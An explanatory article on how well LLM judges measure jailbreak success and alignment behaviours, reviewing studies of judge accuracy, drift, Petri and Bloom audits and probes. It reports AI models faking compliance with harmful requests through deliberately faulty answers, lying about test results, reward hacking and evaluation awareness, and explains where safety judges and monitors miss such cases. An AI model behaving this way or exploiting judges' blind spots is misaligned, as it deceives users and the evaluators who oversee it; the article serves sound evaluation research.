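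A badly chosen cut-off could have caused such results, so the team also calculated the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. For JailJudge on Llama's answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made the judge reliable there. The judges generally did better on Qwen's answers.

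Mistakes in the human labels are unlikely to explain results this poor. The researchers checked 90 of the paid labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them. If 5% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones were mislabelled, about 10% of the labels in the balanced set would be wrong, and a perfect judge would still score about 90%. Different definitions of harm may explain more of the disagreement, because the raters looked for compliance while each judge applied its own criteria.

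### Every labelled answer had already been flagged

The headline comparison with a coin flip needs a large qualification, because people labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT's trained judge had already flagged as harmful. The team filtered the answers this way because most attack attempts end in a refusal and one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling everything would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

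*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that 1,437 of the labelled answers were harmful (78%) and 5,205 were harmless (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The paper also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings, which fits the counts but not the percentages. These figures are from the March 2026 preprint. The abstract that ICML published repeats the total and the near-chance result but doesn't give the split.

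The difference matters because the printed percentages would mean that StrongREJECT was right about most of the answers it flagged, while the counts show it was wrong about nearly four in five. StrongREJECT came close to the human scores on every attack in its original validation, so its low precision here is a warning about distribution shift. However, part of the cause may be that harm was rare among the thousands of attempts, which lowers any judge's precision.

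The selection makes the four tested judges look worse than they would on ordinary outputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a filter flags 90 of the harmful answers and 90 of the safe ones. A second judge is equally accurate but tends to make the same mistakes:

| Group of answers | Number | Second judge flags | Second judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful answers | 100 | 90 | 90% |
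| All safe answers | 900 | 90 | 90% |
| Harmful answers that the filter flagged | 90 | 84 | 93% |
| Safe answers that the filter flagged | 90 | 63 | 30% |

The second judge would be right 90% of the time on a balanced sample of all the answers, but only 62% of the time on a balanced sample of the answers that the filter flagged. The near-chance accuracies in the study therefore apply to hard cases, the answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and do not show that a safety judge would do no better than chance across all of a model's answers.

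The hard cases still matter, because an attack success rate counts the flagged answers. But the study provides little evidence about misses, because nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but other checks give an idea of how much the choice of answers matters. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 human-labelled answers from the set for validating HarmBench's classifier. That set was not limited to previously flagged answers. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The dedicated classifier therefore did far better than chance on this set, but the prompted judges each missed more than a third of the harmful answers,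 which a study of flagged answers could not have measured.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* had people check 100 answers that GPT-4o mini had flagged and 100 that it had passed. The judge made 14 errors, 13 of them among the passed answers. If people had labelled only the flagged answers, as in the coin-flip study, the judge would have looked almost perfect.

### Corrected attack rankings

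*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 60% and a precision of 30%, while another has a reported rate of 40% and a precision of 60%. The corrected rates are 18% and 24%, so the ranking reverses. The paper highlights a similar reversal in its own data, where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack samples many answers, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

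This correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false positives but doesn't add the harmful answers that the judge missed. The corrected rate therefore still understates the success of attacks that produce subtle harm. The corrected ranking is better evidence than the raw one, but it could change again if people labelled a sample of the answers the judge passed and the team corrected for both error rates.

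The team also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had a 22% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, at least one of five flags would be right 71% of the time and at least one of ten 92% of the time. If the judge misinterprets the request, though, all ten flags may be wrong, so people should also read some of the flagged answers.

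The study tested attacks on ordinary models but didn't test defences, some of which train a model to produce meaningless text when it receives a dangerous request. Such text could easily be even harder for a judge to grade, which would be a problem for anyone comparing a new defence with an old one.

### When judges agree with one another and are wrong

A researcher without human labels might use several judges and trust them when they agree. The coin-flip team tested this with a concordance score:

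S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. S is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average S was close to 1, but the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much.

The team then built two datasets from these results. *JudgeStressTest* contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. These judges are bound to do badly on it because it was selected for their mistakes, but it is a fairer test of a new judge. To check whether the answers would also be hard for a judge not used to select them, the team selected hard answers using three judges and tested the fourth. One judge labelled 54% of all answers correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three had all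 got wrong. The judges evidently share many of their mistakes, as in the worked example above.

*ReliableBench* keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, so they still mislabel three answers in ten. Dropping requests that are hard to judge also changes what the benchmark measures. If a researcher drops propaganda requests because the judges struggle with them, a model that writes dangerous propaganda can get a good score. *ReliableBench* is useful for comparing models on the harms it still covers, but a claim based on it should name those harms.

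Other studies have found that safety judges agree only weakly to begin with. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven safety judges label answers to attacks. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.23 overall and 0.095 for one type of multi-turn attack. The paper found systematic disagreement between judges that look for compliance, such as StrongREJECT, and judges that check a list of harmful categories, such as Llama Guard. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges gave the same verdict on only about 22% of some 280,000 answers. The paper uses the majority vote as its main measure, but when judges disagree this often, a majority vote is not a substitute for a human check.

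Two judges can agree on most answers and still often disagree about which ones are harmful. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a new training method with Llama Guard, then had a DeepSeek model re-grade 400 of the answers. The two judges agreed on 90.25% of them, and most of those were answers that both labelled safe. But of the 62 answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the DeepSeek model labelled 26 safe.

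The paper also looked at 252 requests for which Llama Guard labelled the original model's answer unsafe and the newly trained model's answer safe. The second judge labelled 246 of the new answers safe, but it labelled the original answer safe too in 100 of those cases, so it confirmed the change from unsafe to safe in only 146. These results support the claim that the new model is safe on these requests much more strongly than the claim about how much the training improved it.

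### Violent content, regulated advice and six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested judges across topics and languages. In one set, 300 requests asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as an estimate of someone's credit score or a verdict on a job applicant. Another 56 requests concerned violence, self-harm, crime and political misuse. GPT-4o mini answered them all, and Google Translate translated each request and answer from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges then answered six yes/no questions about each answer, including whether it was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it gave enough warnings.

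A judge should give an answer the same verdict in every language if the translation is accurate. The table shows how often two verdicts on the same answer matched on the safety question, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Regulated advice: matching verdicts (%) | Regulated advice: alpha | Violence: matching verdicts (%) | Violence: alpha |
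|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04 | 0.58 | 93.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07 | 0.51 | 97.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25 | 0.46 | 94.67 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75 | 0.29 | 95.47 | 0.75 |
| Command A | 98.67 | 0.09 | 94.62 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100.00 | Undefined | 84.61 | 0.50 |

Command A's verdicts on regulated advice matched 98.67% of the time, yet its alpha was only 0.09. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would arise if the judge distributed the same verdicts at random:

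alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

The observed disagreement across languages was 1.33%. An alpha of 0.09 means that the expected disagreement was about 1.46%, since 1 − 1.33/1.46 = 0.09. Chance would produce 1.46% disagreement if Command A gave about 13 "unsafe" verdicts out of 1,800 (300 answers in six languages). So it called nearly everything safe, and the few answers it called unsafe in one language were mostly not the ones it called unsafe in another. A judge that gave 13 "unsafe" verdicts at random would have had almost the same rate of matching verdicts.

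GPT-4o mini, which had also written the answers, gave every answer the same safety verdict in all six languages. Its alpha is undefined because its verdicts did not vary. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of matching verdicts but the highest alpha. Choosing a judge by raw agreement would therefore have ruled out the one whose verdicts followed the content most consistently.

Command A may have been right about nearly all the answers despite its low alpha, if nearly all of them really were safe. The test contained too few answers that it rated unsafe to show whether it could recognise unsafe answers consistently. Adding answers that people had labelled unsafe would fix this.

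The judges also disagreed with one another. On the safety of regulated advice, the alpha between judges was slightly below zero in every language. For violence, it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. The judges agreed most about whether an answer to a violent request was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9. Part of the difference between topics arose because Haiku rated most of the regulated answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges generally accepted such answers. A company that has decided what advice its chatbot may give should write that decision into the rubric before comparing judges.

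Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of the English and Hindi verdicts. In one case, Gemini rated the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning. They found Gemini better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out, which is a serious weakness when the harm comes from a missing caution about money or medicine.

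These results measure consistency, not accuracy, because the study had no human safety labels. All the answers came from one model. A poor translation could justify a different verdict. The comparison between judges on regulated advice has identical figures for French and Farsi on all six questions, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

Judges' performance also varies by topic within a single language. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, compared several safety judges with reference labels on 35,508 answers to rewritten questions. A model helped produce the labels, and three experts checked samples of them. The judges disagreed with the labels most often in a mixed category called "other", followed by sexual and vulgar content. On several topics, they disagreed with the labels less often for the rewritten questions than for the originals, but the paper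 warns that this isn't evidence of robustness. The rewritten questions may have drawn out more unsafe answers, which would make a judge that flags many answers look more accurate even if it judged in the same way.

### When the judge itself changes

Many judges run on their vendor's servers, and a new version can change the scores even when the prompt and the outputs stay the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions, all of which differed in severity, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The provider of one judge withdrew it partway through the study. A safety team that graded last year's model with the old version and this year's with the new one could mistake a shift of this size for progress or decline.

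Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain why a single correction can't repair every such change. They write a judge's score for an output as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z stands for the judge's assessments of the separate criteria, w for the weight of each criterion, b for its overall severity, and g for the step that turns the result into a rating. A new version can change any of these. They tested this on proposals for machine-learning research, using three pairs of freely available judges.

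| What changes | How it shows | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (b) | All scores move together and the order stays the same | Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Recalibrate using labelled outputs |
| Weights (w) | Outputs change places | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Re-grade everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
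| Rating step (g) | Most outputs get the same score | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

The examples are simplified, since even the Qwen versions ranked some proposals differently. The Mistral case is worrying because the judge still wrote sensible, specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only its explanations might not have noticed the failure. The same version did not collapse when it graded computer code, so passing a check on one task doesn't show that a judge is reliable on another.

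A change in weights could be especially misleading for safety. A new judge might become stricter about insults and more lenient about dangerous chemistry while its average score stayed the same, so recalibrating the average would not fix the problem.

Zhang and Yang propose having both the old and new versions of the judge grade a small fixed set of outputs before the switch, which takes about 200 verdicts. They later applied this procedure to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 fixed proposals, the new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of proposals crossed the cut-off. On the larger pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed, so the small set correctly showed that the new version was stricter but understated by how much.

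None of these studies of version changes used safety labels. *Jev-as-a-Reward* provides a little evidence on safety, although it compares different models rather than successive versions of one. Of the harmless answers with uncertain scores, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 58.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 25.8%. But of the ten harmful answers that the automated scoring had confidently passed, GPT-4o mini caught none and GPT-5.6 Sol caught one. Switching to a stronger judge can therefore remove many false alarms but leave most of the misses.

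For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests mixing a fixed set of human-labelled outputs into the stream that the judge grades. New outputs from the model can't affect the scores on this fixed set, so if those scores move, the judge has changed. In tests on helpfulness ratings, the method detected an unannounced change in the judge's version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the model being graded. Li also tested the common practice of checking for a significant difference every time a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold. A team that checks its judge repeatedly needs a test designed for repeated checks, or a fixed schedule with few checks.

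*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a loss of agreement with people that can occur even when the judge hasn't changed, because its users, their requests or the company's policy have. Results on a fixed set of outputs will still look fine in this situation, and only new labels can reveal the problem.

### What should trigger a fresh check

Eiras and colleagues call for safety judges to come with a stated domain of applicability. This could be a short record of the models, attacks, topics and languages covered by the human labels, plus the judge's version, prompt and cut-off. Any use outside that record is a reason to check the judge again. The plans below are suggestions, and their numbers are the smallest that seem worthwhile.

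| What has changed | What to label or re-grade | When to stop and investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its safety training or a defence | 50 flagged and 50 passed answers from each model in the comparison | The judge's errors differ clearly between the models |
| The attack | 50 flagged and 50 passed answers to the new attack, from many different requests | People reject many of the flags, or find harm among the passes |
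| The topic or the definition of harm | At least 60 harmful and 60 safe answers, labelled by people who know the subject | The judge misses any answer that every rater considers seriously harmful |
| The language | 50 flagged and 50 passed answers, labelled by native speakers, plus 30 previously graded answers in a checked translation | Verdicts change with the language more often than on a rerun |
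| The judge's version, prompt or settings | 50 labelled answers near and far from the cut-off, graded twice by the old and the new judge (200 verdicts) | Scores bunch together, answers change places, or more than 10% cross the cut-off |
| Nothing known, but the system is in continuous use | The fixed set every month, and 50 flagged and 50 passed new answers every quarter | Either set shows more errors than the original validation |

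When more than one of the model, attack, topic and language changes, the samples should cover the combinations. In the coin-flip study, HarmBench's classifier had different accuracies on two models' answers to the same plain requests, so checking each model on one attack and each attack on one model could miss the pairing on which the judge is least accurate.

A sample of 50 passed answers can reveal a judge that often passes harmful answers, but will probably miss one that rarely does. If 13% of passed answers were harmful, as in the check on GPT-4o mini, the sample would almost certainly include some. If only one in 200 were harmful, the sample would contain none 78% of the time. Even when people find no harm in 50 passed answers, the 95% upper limit on the share that are harmful is about 6%.

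If a small check turns up a problem, the researcher should fully estimate the error rates before changing the prompt. *PromptOps* points out that a revision which fixes known failures can break cases the judge used to handle well. Researchers who keep every labelled answer from earlier checks can easily test for this by running the revised judge on all of them. Dev and colleagues' tool can automatically add edited versions of these answers. Their trial found no judge that was reliable across all four benchmarks, so a judge that passes one benchmark should still be tested on the next.

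## Judging alignment properties that a single answer does not show

Measuring a judge's errors requires people who can tell whether an answer is harmful by reading it. Deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage and acting outside an authorised scope are harder to label, because much of the evidence is outside the answer.

If a coding agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) tells its user that all the tests passed when some failed, it lied only if it knew about the failures. A judge would have to find the test results in the transcript, the full record of the session, and check whether the agent had opened them. Praise for a weak business plan is sycophantic if the model would have criticised the same plan when talking to someone who disliked it, so the judge needs to compare two conversations. Deleting a folder may be routine or a serious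 breach, depending on what the user authorised fifty messages earlier, and a bug planted deliberately can look identical to an accidental one.

Labelling long transcripts is also slow. For *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long interactions between models, an expert spent three hours checking an LLM judge's verdicts on one 16-round interaction. At that pace, checking 60 interactions would take 180 hours. The expert disagreed with one verdict, in which the judge had called a newly proposed threshold a falsification because it wasn't in the source file.

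More reading time doesn't always help, because nobody can directly observe what a model believed. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared its judge's labels with the majority view of human annotators. The judge flagged 88.9% of the responses that annotators called deceptive, and annotators agreed with 94.4% of its "deceptive" labels. But the comparison excluded responses that annotators found unclear, and the paper acknowledges that none of the responses has a ground-truth label for deception.

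How a rubric defines a property matters as much as the evidence for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 30,000 responses with two rubrics for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. One rubric reserved its top score for models that changed their answer because of the suspicion, while the other gave its top score for strong, explicit awareness. After correction for chance, the two sets of scores barely agreed on which responses showed awareness, with a kappa of at most 0.09 for every model version. The rubrics also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the cause of the disagreement.

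### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for testing how models behave in simulated situations. A researcher describes a scenario. A model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model uses. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deceiving the user and self-preservation. In a trial of 14 models on 111 scenarios, five models each served as both auditor and judge.

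The announcement of Petri reports no comparison between the judge and human labels. It does report that when the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Among the judges it compares, o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, although it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Anthropic warns that the judge may miss subtle misalignment and advises users to check it against transcripts they have read themselves.

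Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios and used three newer judges, again without reporting a human comparison. Both announcements describe the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute level depends on how many scenarios could bring out a behaviour. This restriction is sensible, but a comparison is still unfair if the judge favours one developer's models, as GPT-5 may have done.

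A lower score can mislead even when the judge is right about every transcript. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for such actions had become less obvious and some models had missed them.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared Petri's judge with their own labels on 65 transcripts. They labelled the transcripts for evaluation awareness, meaning whether the tested model said it suspected it was being tested. A judge that scored one behaviour at a time matched their labels better than the default judge, which scores every dimension at once.

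They then used the single-behaviour judge to score evaluation awareness and whether the audit had kept to its planned scenario, but kept the default judge for "concerning" behaviour because that score summarises the others. The human labels therefore supported only one of the three measures. All 65 transcripts had already been flagged for evaluation awareness, so, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labels provide little evidence about cases the judge misses.

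Petri explores many behaviours at once, whereas Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. To validate Bloom's judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, including blackmail and sycophancy. Their labels had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The team noted that these two models probably did best partly because it had refined the prompts around the models' mistakes.

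A correlation of 0.86 is much higher than G-Eval achieved on summaries, but with 40 transcripts its 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.93. With only three or four transcripts per behaviour, the sample would also probably not show if the judge was excellent on blackmail but poor on sycophancy.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so its users need to know how often the judge is wrong at that cut-off. Gupta and colleagues found better agreement on low and high scores than on medium ones, but they did not report sensitivity or specificity at the cut-off. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

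### The audits in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The comparison with earlier models therefore depends on an LLM judge's scores.

The audit is much larger than the public version of Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method in the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with a separate judge scoring roughly 30 dimensions. Bloom's 40 labelled transcripts can't validate this audit because they come from different scenarios. To rely on the claim "most aligned", a reader would need to know how many of the audit's own transcripts people labelled for each behaviour and how many cases the judge missed.

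*Section 4b*, another online summary, describes a bias check in the Mythos Preview card, in which Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. This is good evidence that the label has little effect on the newer judges. The test doesn't measure their accuracy, and a Claude judge could still overlook a fault it shares with the Claude model it is grading.

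Anthropic's cards also draw on evidence from outside the audit. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company and a review of training data. Pilot users may notice a problem that no simulated scenario brings out, but they are more likely to notice a rude or careless model than one that deceives them.

### Human checks in narrower studies

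Several studies of narrower behaviours describe their human checks in more detail. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests coding models for deception, for instance when a model recognises that a task is impossible but gives a misleading final answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) looks for lies in agents' conversations, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) looks for deceptive speech and movement by agents in simulated social situations. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

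| Study | Human labels | Agreement with people | What was left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | 100 responses | 94.0% for the best of three judges | The chosen judge on responses not used to choose it |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | 60 items, half of them held out | Kappa of 0.815 | No separate limit on missed lies |
| *Lies We Can See* | 48 logs | Kappa of 0.709, against 0.792 between people | Deception that both the people and the judge missed |
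| *BAITBENCH* | 31 labels, 25 of them usable | 19 of 25 for each of two judges | A random sample, since the labels were mostly for hard cases |

The study of agents' lies has the most careful design. Its annotators labelled the held-out items only after the team had fixed the judge's prompt. To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15% on both halves of the data. But the study defines that rate as the share of the judge's "lie" labels that people rejected, which is one minus precision. A judge that labelled only the most obvious lies could easily meet this limit, so only the kappa threshold guards against missed lies.

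The two judges in *BAITBENCH* gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. They agreed on 23 of the human-labelled cases, but people disagreed with them on five of those. The human-labelled cases were deliberately difficult, so the judges are probably more accurate in general.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score sentence completions for alignment from 0 to 10, and validated this judge by comparing its scores on 100 completions with those of GPT-4.1 mini. The paper cites the MT-Bench study as a precedent for this method, although that study compared its judge with people.

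### Harmful-sounding answers with deliberate faults

Judges that read only the output also have a problem when a model pretends to comply with a harmful request. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate faults. In one example, a model gave instructions for synthesising two chemicals that don't exist.

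The team gave more than 80 models harmful requests and asked each model to choose between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Some often chose to pretend, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. More capable models were not reliably more likely to pretend (a correlation of 0.21 across 41 models, p = 0.18). Because the prompt offered pretending as an option, these results don't show how often models pretend when the prompt doesn't suggest it.

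To test the judges, the team then instructed the models to write convincing but faulty answers. They removed refusals and gave the rest to eight judges, including HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard, WildGuard and a StrongREJECT judge based on GPT-5 mini. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, Gemini 2.5 Pro's faulty answers averaged 0.77 with Llama Guard, 0.975 with StrongREJECT and 0.994 with HarmBench's classifier. Llama Guard did best overall, which the team attributes to its also rating a lot of genuinely harmful text as safe. Faulty answers from more capable models generally received higher harm scores, with exceptions such as GPT-5, whose answers averaged only 0.15 across the eight judges.

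Flagging an answer that appears to comply with a harmful request but gives no usable help is correct if the judge is meant to measure compliance, but wrong if it is meant to measure usable harmful content. This error can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives usable help with 10, while model B refuses 60, fakes compliance with 38 and gives usable help with 2. An output-only judge that counts the fakes as successful attacks would report attack success rates of 10% for A and 40% for B, although B gave usable help only a fifth as often.

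Labels from ordinary raters would not correct this, because someone without training in chemistry would probably believe the fake recipe too. The judge and the raters would then agree and both be wrong. However, the judges may have been right that some of the supposed fakes were dangerous. A model told to write a faulty answer may fail to do so, and Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at falsifying them.

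### Tasks with checkable outcomes

Panfilov and colleagues used mathematics to get cases of dishonesty they could verify. They took two rewritten versions of the same school problems, EvilMath with a harmful theme and UnicornMath with a harmless one. They found the problems a model could solve in UnicornMath, then gave it the EvilMath versions with an instruction to answer harmful questions deceptively. They counted a wrong answer to any of these problems as dishonest.

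The correct answer is known, so nobody has to judge whether the model's answer only looks right. The paired versions also help to separate dishonesty from inability, though a model could still make an ordinary mistake on a problem it had solved before. This kind of test can check whether a judge detects deliberate errors in mathematics, but a judge that passes it may still classify a fake chemical recipe as real.

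A program can often check the outcome of an agent's task directly, for example by running the code or checking whether a file was deleted. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether code works or a task was completed, because the judge may not be capable enough. A program can show that an agent's report was false, but not why the agent made it.

### Agreement with independent measures

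Another substitute is to compare the judge with a measure that uses different evidence. Panfilov and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake answers from three models and at most 4.8% of their answers to ordinary requests. The fake and ordinary answers also differ in subject, so a probe that detected dangerous topics rather than dishonesty could produce the same result. EvilMath is a better test because its honest and dishonest answers both concern harmful themes.

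The team also had GPT-5 read each model's written reasoning along with its answer. The table gives F1 scores on EvilMath. F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 100.

| Model being checked | Probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of eight models | 49.2 | 47.0 |

A judge that sees the reasoning can therefore detect some deception that is hard to find from the answer alone. The team thinks GPT-5 did well because the models often wrote down their intention to deceive. The probes read activations from both the reasoning and the answer, so the two measures are less independent than they seem. When the team trained a model whose written reasoning did not reflect its behaviour, the probe gave no useful signal. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers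 don't have for most commercial models.

Agreement between two evaluations needs the same scrutiny. Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour themselves as judges, in the same order as an earlier Anthropic system card, which is useful evidence that the result can be reproduced. But Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom examples that mirrored the card's test, so Bloom could share that test's weaknesses. The ranking also changed considerably with the amount of reasoning the evaluator model did.

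### Models with a known behaviour

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a particular behaviour, through training or instructions. Gupta and colleagues used instructions to make ten, each with a quirk such as flattery or excessive deference to users. They ran 50 conversations with each one and 50 with the same model without the instructions. They hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

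This test shows that the whole procedure, from writing scenarios to scoring them, responds when a behaviour becomes more common. It doesn't show whether the judge is right about individual conversations. A model told to flatter users may not do so every time, and the ordinary model may sometimes flatter them too, so we can't calculate sensitivity and specificity by labelling every conversation from the first model harmful and every one from the second harmless.

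The test was also easier than detecting most natural misbehaviour. Gupta and colleagues instructed each organism with the same description that Bloom used to define the behaviour, so it acted out what the judge was meant to detect and had no reason to hide it. A model trained to deceive, rather than instructed to, could provide a harder test, but the researcher would still have to show that its deception resembles the kind that might arise by accident.

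A researcher studying a narrow behaviour can combine several of these methods. In the coding example, they could plant a failing test in half the sessions, record whether the agent opened the results, and have people read only its final report to the user. The session record would show whether the report was false and whether the agent had seen the evidence, so the readers wouldn't have to guess. The resulting error rates would apply to false reports about test results, not to flattery or sabotage, and a few of those reports might still be honest misreadings.

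## Choosing a fair baseline and deciding what the judge may be used for

A researcher who has measured a safety judge's errors still has to show that the judge is worth using. This requires comparing it with a baseline, an existing method tested on the same labelled answers. A fair baseline is a method that a sensible person might otherwise have used for the job.

Suppose a team reports that its new safety judge separates harmful answers from safe ones much better than G-Eval does. If the G-Eval prompt asked about coherence, the team has learned very little, because outperforming a judge that wasn't assessing harm doesn't show that the new one assesses it well. Even if the prompt asked about harm, a weak judge is easy to beat, so readers need to know how often that version of G-Eval agrees with people about harm.

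### G-Eval in alignment papers

Papers that name G-Eval as the safety judge to beat seem to be rare. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) comes close, but it uses G-Eval to measure results, not as a competitor. It identifies the neurons (units inside a model) that influence which values the model's text expresses, then edits them to strengthen or weaken a value. The models include Qwen2-0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper compares several methods of finding these neurons by each method's average G-Eval score after editing, on three sets of material about values (PVQ40, ValueBench and ValueInsight).

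Any claim that one method controls values better than another depends on whether the scores measure those values. The paper describes G-Eval as a framework for assessing the quality of generated text and repeats its formula, but the formula can't show what the scores measure. To judge that, a reader needs the rubric for each value, the name of the judge model and a comparison with people's ratings of the same values.

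The name "G-Eval" no longer identifies a particular judge. Confident AI offers G-Eval in its DeepEval evaluation library for "ANY custom criteria". *LuxInstruct* (2025), a paper presenting a Luxembourgish dataset, used DeepEval's version with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3, on a scale from 0 to 1. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a paper on creating test data automatically, used Gemini models, a scale from 1 to 10 and a pass mark of 8. These are reasonable adaptations, but a results table that lists only "G-Eval" could refer to any of them.

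### Four versions to compare

A team with a new safety judge can choose among at least four baselines, and a win over each one supports a different claim.

| Baseline | Rubric | Model | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval as published | Coherence or another quality | GPT-4 | The new judge detects harm better than a quality score does |
| G-Eval with a safety rubric | Harm, with steps the model writes | Same as the new judge | The new method improves on G-Eval's procedure |
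| Plain safety prompt | The same definition of harm, without extra steps | Same as the new judge | The new method adds something to what the model can already do |
| Dedicated safety classifier | The definition or categories it was built for | Its own | The new judge is better than a tool people already use for this |

The plain prompt matters as a baseline because most of G-Eval's agreement with people on SummEval came from GPT-4 itself, and it costs almost nothing to run. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) shows how to design such a comparison. It notes that G-Eval, unlike a simpler rating prompt, has the model write its own evaluation steps and restricts the output to a number. A researcher can turn each of these features on or off while keeping the model the same.

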